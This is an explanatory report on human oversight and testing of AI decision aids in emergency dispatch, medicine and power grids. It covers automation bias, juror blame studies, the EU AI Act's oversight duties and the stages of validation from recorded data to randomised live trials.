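Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tried social accountability as a remedy for automation bias with two groups of participants. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the 2000 experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but leaves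 open how far findings about people answering to other people apply to people working with machines.

The effect of accountability depends on what operators have to answer for. An operator who must answer for accuracy has a reason to check the aid against other information. Many dispatch centres also track how quickly staff handle calls, and a dispatcher whose supervisor asks only about speed has a reason to check less.

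Whether people already feel accountable may also matter. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. In a more recent experiment with a decision-support dashboard, participants who learned that the system could make errors verified its output more thoroughly, but those who learned that they were responsible for the decision did not. Reminding trained staff that they are responsible therefore looks like a weak remedy, particularly when they have known it for years.

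### What jurors make of a radiologist who disagrees with AI

How much blame an operator expects depends partly on how outsiders will judge the case. Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues studied such judgments in more than 1,300 American adults (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Each participant read one of two hypothetical cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality and the patient or family sued. The patient had bleeding in the brain in one case, and in the other had an abnormality in the chest and died after delayed treatment.

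The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or had found it, with or without information about how often it was wrong. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, from a company that sells radiology software, gives the share who did so in the brain case as 72.9%. Giving participants the AI's error rates reduced the tendency to blame the radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

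That last finding applies to the Copenhagen figures. A jury told only that the software warned of a cardiac arrest may think the dispatcher ignored an obvious danger. If the jury also hears that more than four in five such warnings are false, dismissing the warning looks much more like an ordinary judgement that went wrong. The deployer can give the jury that figure only if it has tracked outcomes.

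The order of work also affected blame. In a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors, covered in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist called the scan normal. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they had read the scan only once, after the AI's alert. The share was 53% when the radiologist had read it once alone and again after the alert, although the mistake and the harm were the same. This gives hospitals a legal reason to have clinicians judge first, besides any gain in accuracy. But AJMC (2026) notes that the results may not predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

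Both experiments measured how members of the public judged written cases, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Neither experiment showed radiologists changing their behaviour, so the idea that jurors' views affect how much clinicians rely on AI is an inference. Still, clinicians who read about these results could reasonably conclude that overruling an AI is legally risky.

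### How fear of blame pushes operators either way

The pressure can be put into numbers. Let *k* be how many needless ambulances are as bad as one missed cardiac arrest. It makes sense to act on an alert when the probability *p* that it is right exceeds

1 / (1 + *k*)

If the service considers a missed arrest as bad as 20 needless ambulances, dispatchers should act whenever the probability of an arrest, *p*, is above 1/21, or about 5%. An average Copenhagen alert, at 18%, is well above that threshold.

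Fear of blame may change the *k* a dispatcher applies, even when the aid and the dispatcher's skill stay the same. If every ignored alert that proves correct leads to an inquiry, and nobody asks about needless ambulances, a missed arrest might feel 200 times worse to the dispatcher than a wasted trip. The dispatcher then sends an ambulance whenever the chance of an arrest is above 0.5%, even with good reason to think the alert is false. If managers question every wasted ambulance and rarely trace missed arrests back to a call, *k* might fall to 3. That raises the threshold to 25%, and the dispatcher dismisses the average alert.

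Accountability can also make people less willing to accept good advice from software. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla designed an experiment to test this possibility in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. They reasoned that people who are more accountable examine information more critically, so a high but imperfect accuracy rate draws their attention to an algorithm's flaws. Because people tend to punish algorithms more than humans for errors, the same rate might make them more comfortable relying on a human adviser but less comfortable relying on an algorithm.

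Screen design can add to the pressure to accept alerts. The log above required a reason for dismissing the alert, whereas many systems let staff accept one with a single click, and busy staff will notice that accepting is easier. A service that wants staff to take care over both choices should review a random sample of accepted alerts along with the dismissed ones, and ask the same questions about each.

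### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires several of these mechanisms in systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatch, or triages emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives an example very similar to the Copenhagen aid, software that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and assists the call-taker. A tool that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords falls outside this category.

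*Article 12*, *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26* of the Act matter most here. The European Commission publishes their current wording. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific items to log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A dispatch aid's logs could therefore fail to show clearly whether the dispatcher dismissed an alert. A deployer that wants this recorded should require it in the contract.

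Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and how to collect and interpret the logs. The instructions must also cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate", so the ambulance service could expect to learn of any known weakness on calls about children. The provider's duty is to inform the deployer, so the service has to pass the warning on to the dispatcher.

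Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not prevent all the errors that the bias causes. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced how often people followed an aid's wrong instructions but not how often they missed events it had failed to announce. In the same experiment, two people working together made both kinds of error about as often as one person alone. This casts some doubt on Article 14's extra safeguard for biometric identification, which generally requires two people to confirm a match separately, although separate checks may work better than monitoring together.

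Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law requires otherwise. A service that keeps logs only for the minimum period may have lawfully deleted them by the time a family complains after seven months. Employers must tell affected workers before introducing a high-risk system, and deployers of Annex III systems that help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used.

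None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, six days earlier, and postponed them. It gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. The wording of the four articles did not change. The new dates are:

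| System | Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, such as a dispatch aid | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as some medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date, with an unchanged design | Only after a significant design change |
| As in the row above, but intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

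A private clinic could therefore keep using an old, unchanged aid without ever coming under these rules, while a public ambulance service with the same aid has until August 2030 to comply. For regulated products, the Commission may also limit some requirements, including those in Articles 12 to 14, where other EU product law protects people at least as well. The Act mostly does not apply directly to aviation, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation safety rules.

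A related duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but since the amendment it expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published guidance on human oversight that deployers can use until the other duties apply.

American aviation rules, by contrast, hold pilots legally responsible for the aircraft even while software is flying it, and the courts have upheld this, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). This makes it clear who must answer, but it also turns pilots into moral crumple zones. The EU articles place duties on the companies and employers around the operator, while national law mostly determines who compensates an injured patient. A European dispatcher could still lose a negligence case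 under that law, but after December 2027 their lawyer could ask whether the service had given them the training, authority and support that Article 26 requires.

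## The stages of testing, from recorded data to live use

An ambulance service cannot show a court that its dispatchers had a sound decision aid and the means to oversee it until both the software and the people using it have been tested. Developers and deployers usually test in stages, starting where a mistake harms nobody. Few aids go through all the stages below, and an aid that does badly often goes back to an earlier stage.

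| Stage | What goes in | What testers measure | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | Recorded cases with known outcomes | Errors, calibration, differences between groups | How often the aid is right on past cases | Whether it works on today's data or changes decisions |
| Simulation without people | Artificial or replayed cases, and a program that responds to the aid | Errors and simulated consequences | How the aid copes when one step affects the next | How operators respond |
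| Simulation with operators | Staged cases, the working display, trained staff | Decisions with and without advice, time, workload | Whether staff can tell right advice from wrong in an exercise | Whether they do so in real work |
| Digital twin | Data from one real system, and a model of how it responds | Match with the real system, simulated effects of advice | Likely effects at that site | Effects of anything the model leaves out |
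| Shadow trial | Live data, with the output hidden from operators | Errors, missing data, delays, number of alerts | Whether the aid works on real cases at that site | Reliance, or any effect on outcomes |
| Supervised live use | Real cases and visible advice, on a small scale | Overrides, near misses, workload | Whether wider use is safe enough to try | How much the aid improves outcomes |
| Randomised live trial | Real cases, with advice for a randomly chosen group | Decisions and outcomes in both groups | Whether the advice changed them | Whether the effect holds elsewhere or after an update |

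A shadow trial tests the aid on real data but cannot test how operators rely on it, because nobody acts on the output. A simulation with operators tests this reliance, but lacks real stakes, real workload and the long runs of ordinary cases between emergencies. Combining the two results does not establish how operators will use the aid in live work. If an aid flags 85% of cardiac arrests in a shadow trial, and dispatchers act on 80% of correct alerts in a simulation, a service might expect them to act on correct alerts in 68% of arrests (0.85 × 0.80). That estimate holds only if a tired dispatcher on a night shift responds to alerts as participants did in the simulation.

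### Recorded data and simulated events

Retrospective validation takes little effort because the cases and their outcomes already exist. A service can run an aid on last year's calls, compare its alerts with the cardiac arrest register, and repeat the test with another threshold. The test must exclude any calls that the developer used to train the model, and calls from a later period or another city make it tougher.

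Old recordings come from dispatchers who worked without the aid. A dispatcher who sees an alert in the first minute may ask different questions, which would change the rest of the transcript. The records also show only what happened after the decision the dispatcher made. *AI as an intervention* recommends causal off-policy evaluation, a family of methods that use past data to estimate what would have happened under a different decision rule. In one version, analysts take the cases in which staff did what the aid would have advised, and give more weight to the kinds of case in which staff seldom made that choice. The estimate can be badly wrong if staff based their choices on something missing from the records, such as the panic in a caller's voice.

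A simulation can show consequences of a recommendation that are missing from the records. If the aid recommends the nearest ambulance, the program sends it, leaving its district uncovered, and then generates the next call. Testers can run thousands of nights this way, including storms and major accidents that the service has seen once or never. But the results depend on the rules in the program, as they did with Hani and colleagues' artificial drivers.

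### A high score on simulated patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports scores of 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians on more typical emergency department cases.

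Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, explain how the test works in an earlier version of the research. They turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. The physician or the AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a final diagnosis. Another language model has the case file and provides a finding only when the request is specific enough. If the file lacks a test result, the model generates a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

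This is a more demanding test than a multiple-choice exam or a complete case summary. Medical AI usually receives all the information about a patient at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), whereas MAI-DxO had to decide what to find out next. A hospital can reasonably conclude that the system is very good at investigating a well-documented case.

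However, the hospital cannot conclude that its doctors would get 83% of such cases right with the system's help, because the study compared the AI with physicians who worked without it. To see how much this matters, assume that MAI-DxO is right whenever the physician is. In 47 cases out of 100, only the AI is right, and the accuracy of the two together is

36% + 47% × (share of those 47 cases in which the physician accepts the AI's answer)

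A physician who accepts half of these answers would reach 59.5%. The study did not measure what share of the answers physicians accept, which could be high or low depending on how the system presents its advice and how much time the physician has.

The size of the lead also depends on the comparison. Physicians scored only 22% without reference materials, and EconoTimes notes that the study did not include specialist teams. The simulated patient is easier to question than a real one, because the model playing the patient has the case file, replies in clinical language and can always give details such as when the pain began. The study also did not measure whether patients would have recovered sooner.

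Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. This would test the system on real patients' answers, but researchers would need another study to learn how physicians use its advice.

### Bringing operators into the simulation

Testers can learn about reliance by having trained staff use the display on staged cases. The testers know the right answer to every case, can plant errors in the advice, as Qazi and colleagues did, and can give the same call to thirty dispatchers. They can also ask the staff for a judgement before the advice appears.

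Rare events are hard to reproduce in simulation. If cardiac arrests made up 0.7% of calls, as in Copenhagen, a session of 20 simulated calls would have only about one chance in eight of including one, so researchers have to add more. Participants then expect cardiac arrests, whereas a dispatcher at work may go several shifts without one. A busy hour is easier to stage, but it does not affect people in the same way as the eleventh hour of a night shift. Participants also know that no patient will die if they ignore an alert.

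A digital twin simulates one particular place more closely. A twin of an ambulance service could start with the current vehicles, road closures and waiting patients, and testers could use it with or without operators. For air traffic control, Project Bluebird has built a digital twin of UK airspace. Testers should first check that the twin's forecasts match what then happens in the real system, because otherwise the simulated effects of the advice are weak evidence of what it would do in practice.

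Live data can keep a twin accurate only while events in the twin match those in the real system. Once a simulated dispatcher sends ambulance 14 where the real dispatcher sent ambulance 9, the simulated city begins to differ from the real one, and the model must predict everything that follows. Its predictions may be reliable for the next ten minutes but much less so for the rest of the shift.

### Shadow trials

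In a shadow trial, the aid runs on live data in its intended setting while staff work without seeing its output. Medical researchers more often call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, which showed that a model had failed completely. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys were obstructed and would need surgery. On past images its AUROC was 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of scoring a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

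From August to December 2020, clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50. At the chosen threshold, the model classified every kidney as obstructed, including all 387 that were not. The new patients were younger than the original ones, and their obstructed kidneys were more often on the right, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. Most of the drop in performance came from the image file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs before analysis raised the AUROC to 0.85. After retraining on both datasets, the model reached an AUROC of 0.91 in a second silent trial.

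The second trial also gives a rough idea of how many alerts clinicians would have to handle. The model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others. With 75 obstructed kidneys among 711, that comes to about 73 correct alerts and 293 false ones, so one alert in five was right. A hospital can use these figures to plan for the extra work, but not to predict whether surgeons would soon start to ignore the alerts.

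Hiding the output makes accuracy easier to measure. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery. If surgeons had seen the predictions, they might have operated because of a high score, and the prediction would then have counted as correct. A correct warning of deterioration can instead look false if a nurse acts on it and prevents the deterioration.

Researchers can also use a shadow trial to find an upper limit on the benefit of an alert. They compare when each alert came with when staff recognised the problem themselves, and count the cases in which a correct alert would have come early enough to help. If there are hardly any, the service can abandon the aid without running a live trial.

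How long a shadow trial takes depends on how rare the condition is. To estimate a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 percentage points either way, a dispatch service needs roughly this many cardiac arrests:

1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 196

The Copenhagen model processed about 69 confirmed arrests a month, so the trial would take just under three months there. A service with a tenth as many arrests would need more than two years.

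### What silent trials measure, and the CANAIRI proposals

Most silent trials concentrate on the software. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, *Nature Health*, February 2026) found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. The studies overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUROC, sensitivity and the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer reported checking the outputs against the facts in the clinic where the trial took place, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The studies also paid comparatively little attention to how staff would interact with the aid or to consulting the people it would affect.

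Poor checking matters because a convenient record can be wrong. If a hospital compares an aid's predictions with billing codes that omit a diagnosis, it will count a correct alert for that diagnosis as an error. Staff don't see the output at this stage, so it is partly understandable that researchers neglect them, but researchers can still learn a good deal about the work. Kwong and colleagues measured how long their software took to produce a prediction (less than a minute on average), discussed it with the clinical team and gave families a questionnaire.

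No formal guidelines exist for silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An international group, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), is trying to develop some. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that hospitals could use silent trials for much more than measuring accuracy, such as choosing alert thresholds, checking fairness among local patients and finding out whether an aid fits the way staff work.

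CANAIRI calls the broader version a "translational trial". It would also cover human factors, public acceptance, law and ethics, costs, environmental effects and regulation, according to Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*. The group plans to find out what hospitals do now, agree on good practice and write guidance. *The CANAIRI in the coal mine* reports that the group is also building a toolkit and has early findings from a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of the panel's views between rounds.

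McCradden, who leads the project, has called the silent trial "the 'algorithm graveyard'" and wants it to become a compulsory step in adopting medical AI. The Toronto kidney model is a good argument for this, since a harmless test caught a fault that tests on past images had missed. But until there are standards, a hospital could satisfy such a requirement by reporting an AUROC and little else. A small hospital might also wait years for enough cases of a rare disease. A rule would be more useful if it specified what to check, such as verified outcomes and the timing of alerts, instead of only requiring a trial.

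### From supervised use to a randomised trial

Live use normally begins on a small scale. A dispatch centre might switch on the aid for four volunteers on weekday mornings, while a senior colleague listens to the calls and has authority to stop the test. The centre can see when dispatchers override alerts, ask them why, and discover, for example, that the warning covers the address field, but it can't tell how much the aid helps. It has no comparison group, and results from volunteers on a quiet shift with an expert beside them are a poor guide to how other dispatchers would perform.

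Randomisation creates that comparison by using chance to determine where staff have the aid. The simplest way is to randomise patients or cases. Blomberg and colleagues did this in Copenhagen by randomising whether the dispatcher saw an alert on a call that the model had flagged. All dispatchers took both kinds of call, so differences in their skill tended to cancel out.

The weakness of this design is contamination, where the aid influences cases that are supposed to go without it. A dispatcher who has seen thirty alerts may learn which phrases trigger them and listen for those phrases on every call. That is good for patients, but it makes the aid look less effective than it is.

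Contamination can make a trial much larger and longer. If dispatchers recognise 78% of cardiac arrests without an aid and 84% with it, a trial needs about 670 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If contamination raises recognition in the comparison group to 81%, the trial needs about 2,500 in each group. With 69 arrests a month, it would take six years instead of about 19 months.

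Contamination can also make an aid look better than it is. Dispatchers who are used to alerts may take the absence of one as a sign that there is no arrest. If the trial withholds an alert without telling them, they may miss an arrest that they would have recognised before the aid was introduced. Telling them when the aid is off avoids this problem, but they may then take extra care on those calls.

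To prevent an operator from carrying lessons between the two groups, researchers often randomise operators instead of cases. Half the dispatchers then have the aid on every call and the other half never do. The drawback is that calls handled by the same person tend to have similar results, so 20 calls from one dispatcher provide less information than one call from each of 20 dispatchers. The number of cases has to grow by a factor of

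1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of cases per operator and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between operators. With 20 arrests per dispatcher and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The trial would need about 2,600 arrests in total, compared with 1,340 if it randomised calls and there were no contamination, or 5,000 with the contamination above. Randomising dispatchers is therefore the better choice here, provided that the service can find 130 of them.

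Dispatchers may still overhear one another or swap tips during a break. In that case researchers can randomise whole centres, often through a staggered introduction, also known as a stepped-wedge trial. Every centre starts without the aid, and the centres adopt it in random order:

| | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre A | No aid | Aid | Aid | Aid |
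| Centre B | No aid | No aid | Aid | Aid |
| Centre C | No aid | No aid | No aid | Aid |

Centres may be more willing to join if they all eventually get the aid, and the trainers can visit them one at a time. But most of the calls with the aid come later in the year, so if a public campaign in August teaches callers to describe cardiac arrests more clearly, a simple before-and-after comparison would make the improvement look like an effect of the aid. Analysts allow for this by comparing centres with and without the aid in the same months, although three centres would be far too few for a reliable answer.

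Whichever design they choose, researchers also need to record when the advice appeared and what operators did with it. If a trial finds no benefit, staff may have ignored correct alerts, or they may have already known what the alerts reported. A better display might help in the first case but would not in the second.

### Reporting standards and tests in the field

Two reporting standards help readers find this information in medical studies. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers early, small-scale live use of AI decision support. Researchers should describe the users and their training, how often and why users departed from the advice, any errors and safety problems, and changes to the system during the study. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to CONSORT, the general standard for reporting randomised trials in medicine. Researchers should state which version of the AI they used, how they handled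 poor or missing data, and how the output contributed to decisions.

The review *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* lists many other frameworks, including one for urology alone. A checklist cannot make up for a trial that was too small, but it makes the weakness easier to see. It can also prevent confusion between stages, because a "prospective" study may be either a shadow trial or a live one. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on medical AI after development, separates the two and judges that direct evidence from live use is limited and comes disproportionately from radiology.

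Armed forces have long separated tests of equipment from tests of people using it. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specifications. American law defines operational test and evaluation as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether the system is effective and suitable for typical military users. For major weapons programmes, an assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not qualify as operational testing, and the contractor's employees may take part only to the extent that they would in combat.

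The same rules would improve many tests of civilian aids. Ordinary dispatchers would use the software on an ordinary Saturday night, without the developer's engineers there to explain an odd alert or restart a server. Military testers have to stage the fighting, so participants in their operational tests know that the enemy is not real. An ambulance service can test its aid on the real emergencies it receives every day, once the earlier stages have given it good reason to think this is safe.

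## Why many systems are validated only in simulation

Few decision aids get from recorded data to live use. The best count comes from intensive care, where bedside monitors produce plenty of data. In *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,263 studies published between July 2020 and June 2024. They rated each by technology readiness level (TRL), using a 1-to-9 scale introduced by NASA that measures how far a technology has come from idea to routine use. About three quarters of the studies had not got past a prototype, and only 25 had brought a model into a working intensive care unit.

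### Counts from intensive care and the power grid

Some of the same researchers had already rated 494 studies on the same scale in *Moving from bytes to bedside* (van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues, 2021).

| Stage reached | Studies up to July 2020 | Studies from July 2020 to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype or earlier (TRL 1–4) | 441 (89.3%) | 936 (74%) |
| Test on data from another place or period (TRL 5) | 35 (7.1%) | 302 (24%) |
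| Live data, output hidden from staff (TRL 6) | 8 (1.6%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| Trial of how the model fits into the work (TRL 7) | 0 | 5 (0.4%) |
| Trial of the model's effects (TRL 8) | 10 (2.0%) | 15 (1.2%) |
| Routine use (TRL 9) | 0 | 0 |

The share of studies that tested a model on outside data more than tripled, which is progress because such a test can expose a model that works only where it was developed. The share that reached a working unit did not grow, at 3.6% in the first review (18 of 494) and 2.0% in the second. Within the later period, it rose slightly, from 1% of studies published in 2020 to 3% in 2024.

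These figures describe published research, not the products that hospitals use. The zero in the last row means the reviewers found no study of a model in routine use, but a hospital may rely on a commercial aid every day and never publish anything about it. The 2% is not a success rate either, because Berkhout and colleagues did not follow individual models over time. A prototype from 2023 may still reach patients, and many prototypes deserve to go no further. The finding that none of the 30 studies of generative AI had reached a working unit by June 2024 is probably the most out of date.

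Most of this work also uses past records rather than simulation. Of the 1,215 later studies that developed a model, 46% used versions of MIMIC, a research database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Although the records come from real patients, testing a model on them involves no operator, just like a simulation without people.

Power grid researchers depend on simulation. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 studies of software that detects, classifies or locates electrical faults. Only 16.0% of them, or about 19, used any real-world data. Many models scored almost perfectly, but mostly on signals without noise, gaps or delays. A newer benchmark dataset, *EvEMTBench* (2026), is still synthetic, and its developers caution that results on it do not establish performance in the field.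 Protection equipment normally disconnects a faulty line automatically within milliseconds, so the review covers technology closely related to decision support, not decision support itself.

*Novel Artificial Intelligence Applications in Energy* (2025) prioritized studies with practical deployments, but only 23 of its 129 studies described commercial-scale use lasting more than a year. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) found very few real deployments of reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error.

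Lee and colleagues' review found a similar shortage of live trials for emergency calls. These percentages should not be applied to rail dispatching, ship navigation or disaster management, where the data, regulators and dangers differ.

### Why testing stops early

Berkhout and colleagues list several barriers to live use, but they counted the stages studies had reached, not the reasons researchers stopped. The evidence that a gap exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular cause.

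The most obvious reason is that a wrong recommendation in a live control room could endanger people, for example by blacking out a town. The risk is greatest with software that has to make mistakes to learn. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) found that operators had tested and deployed such methods only in some low-risk, local systems.

Because of that danger, a hospital that wants software to influence treatment may need an ethics committee's consent and, depending on what the software does, clearance for it as a medical device. A study of old records usually involves far less paperwork, and the difference can discourage university teams from running live trials. The rules don't necessarily make companies run them either, so approved software may not have been tested in live use. Berkhout and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the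 AI applications approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included prospective studies to monitor them once on the market.

Researchers often cannot get live data, or even recent data. Grid companies sign confidentiality agreements and must obey laws that protect critical infrastructure, according to Oelhaf and colleagues. Many have no system for archiving high-frequency measurements, and a fault can itself interrupt the recording. In 82.5% of the 119 grid studies, other researchers had no access to the data. When a hospital does open its records, as with MIMIC, much of the field studies the same patients.

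An aid in live use must also work with equipment that the deployer bought years ago. The Toronto kidney model failed largely because its images arrived in a different file format, a problem that a tidy research dataset would not have revealed. A grid model might have to run on a small processor inside a relay, the device that trips a circuit breaker, and answer within milliseconds. Most of the studies that Oelhaf and colleagues reviewed did not consider limits on time or memory.

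Simulation also makes scoring easier. In a simulated grid, the researcher places the fault and so knows its type, location and start time. After a real fault, an expert may have to work these out from several incomplete recordings. Recommendations are even harder to score, because real records cover only what followed the dispatcher's own choice, while a simulator can also produce a result for the alternative.

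Live trials take time from staff who are already busy with their jobs. If a trial asks dispatchers to spend 30 seconds after each call recording what they thought of the advice, and the centre takes 500 calls a day, that adds more than four hours of work every day. The centre also has to train the staff and find someone to check the outcomes. A retrospective study doesn't add to the dispatchers' work.

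Money and prestige favour new models. Berkhout and colleagues write that most funding goes to developing models rather than putting existing ones into use, and that deployers often see too little return on their investment. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that a proof of concept on old data is relatively easy to produce. In research on grid control, competitions have also encouraged the development of new models. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes remarkable growth in this research since a 2019 challenge, which led to several more on increasingly complex simulated networks. Competitors use the same software, so they can compare their methods fairly, but they can win without testing those methods in a control room.

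The choice of what to predict may reflect the same incentives. About a third of the intensive care studies at TRL 5 or below predicted whether patients would die, while none of the 25 at higher levels did. Deaths are easy to find in a database, which makes them a convenient target, but it is less clear what a nurse should do differently for a patient with a 40% chance of dying.

Failed attempts are also less likely to be published. In the energy review, 89% of the studies reported improvements. The reviewers looked for projects that had appeared only as conference abstracts and found 12, three of which had ended because of technical problems. Full reports on those three could have helped the next deployer more than another report of success in the laboratory.

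Some deployers have no plan for what follows a prototype. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) reports a survey in which 63% of respondents considered machine learning important for operating the power system. Half described scattered interest from several departments, with isolated prototypes and no common roadmap. A company could draw up a roadmap fairly cheaply, and a funder could pay for more live trials, but neither can do much to reduce the number of cases needed to show that a dangerous failure is rare.

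### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose an aid has made *n* decisions without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the decisions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and so

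*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

A service must make 300,000 decisions without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. At 500 decisions a day, that takes 600 days. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 decisions, or roughly 950 days.

Even a very good aid can fail this test by bad luck. If its true error rate is 1 in a million, ten times better than required, the chance of 300,000 decisions without an error is only about 74%. Ten similar centres could finish in 60 days by pooling their results if they all used the same version. A centre working alone may well not finish before the developer replaces the model.

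The result also holds only for the mix of cases in the test. If one call in 10,000 concerns an accident with many casualties, a 600-day test of 300,000 calls will include about 30 of them. Even if the system fails on none of those 30, the upper bound on its failure rate for such accidents is still about 10%, so the service would learn little about the calls it may worry about most.

### The case for simulation

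A simulator can stage a major accident on demand and repeat it with a different version of the aid, one fewer ambulance or a failed radio link, so testers can see what each change does. On a real power grid, some types of fault may never occur while researchers are recording. Simulation is often the only realistic way to test an aid on rare and dangerous events.

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for people who test military systems, argues that a simulator needs only as much realism as the question requires. A very crude landscape may be enough to study how people and software share decisions. Testers can also include real data and equipment in a simulation. Oelhaf and colleagues recommend feeding recordings of real faults into physical protection equipment, which checks both the hardware and the model against disturbances that actually occurred.

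The formula above also works in a simulator, but the result applies only to the simulated world. If an aid makes 300,000 decisions there without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 100,000 for events like those the programmers created. Nobody can calculate from this how it will handle events they did not think of. Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving that there are none. If the aid sends one ambulance to two fires at once, engineers can replay the event, check that the simulator did not cause the error, and fix the aid before anyone depends on it.

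Decision aids often appear to perform better before they are used in ordinary working conditions. In the energy review, laboratory studies reported average improvements of 45%, compared with 28% for commercial deployments. These were different systems, and small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, so the difference does not measure how much any one system's performance drops outside the laboratory. It is still a good reason for deployers not to base budgets on laboratory results.

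### Patriot in 2003

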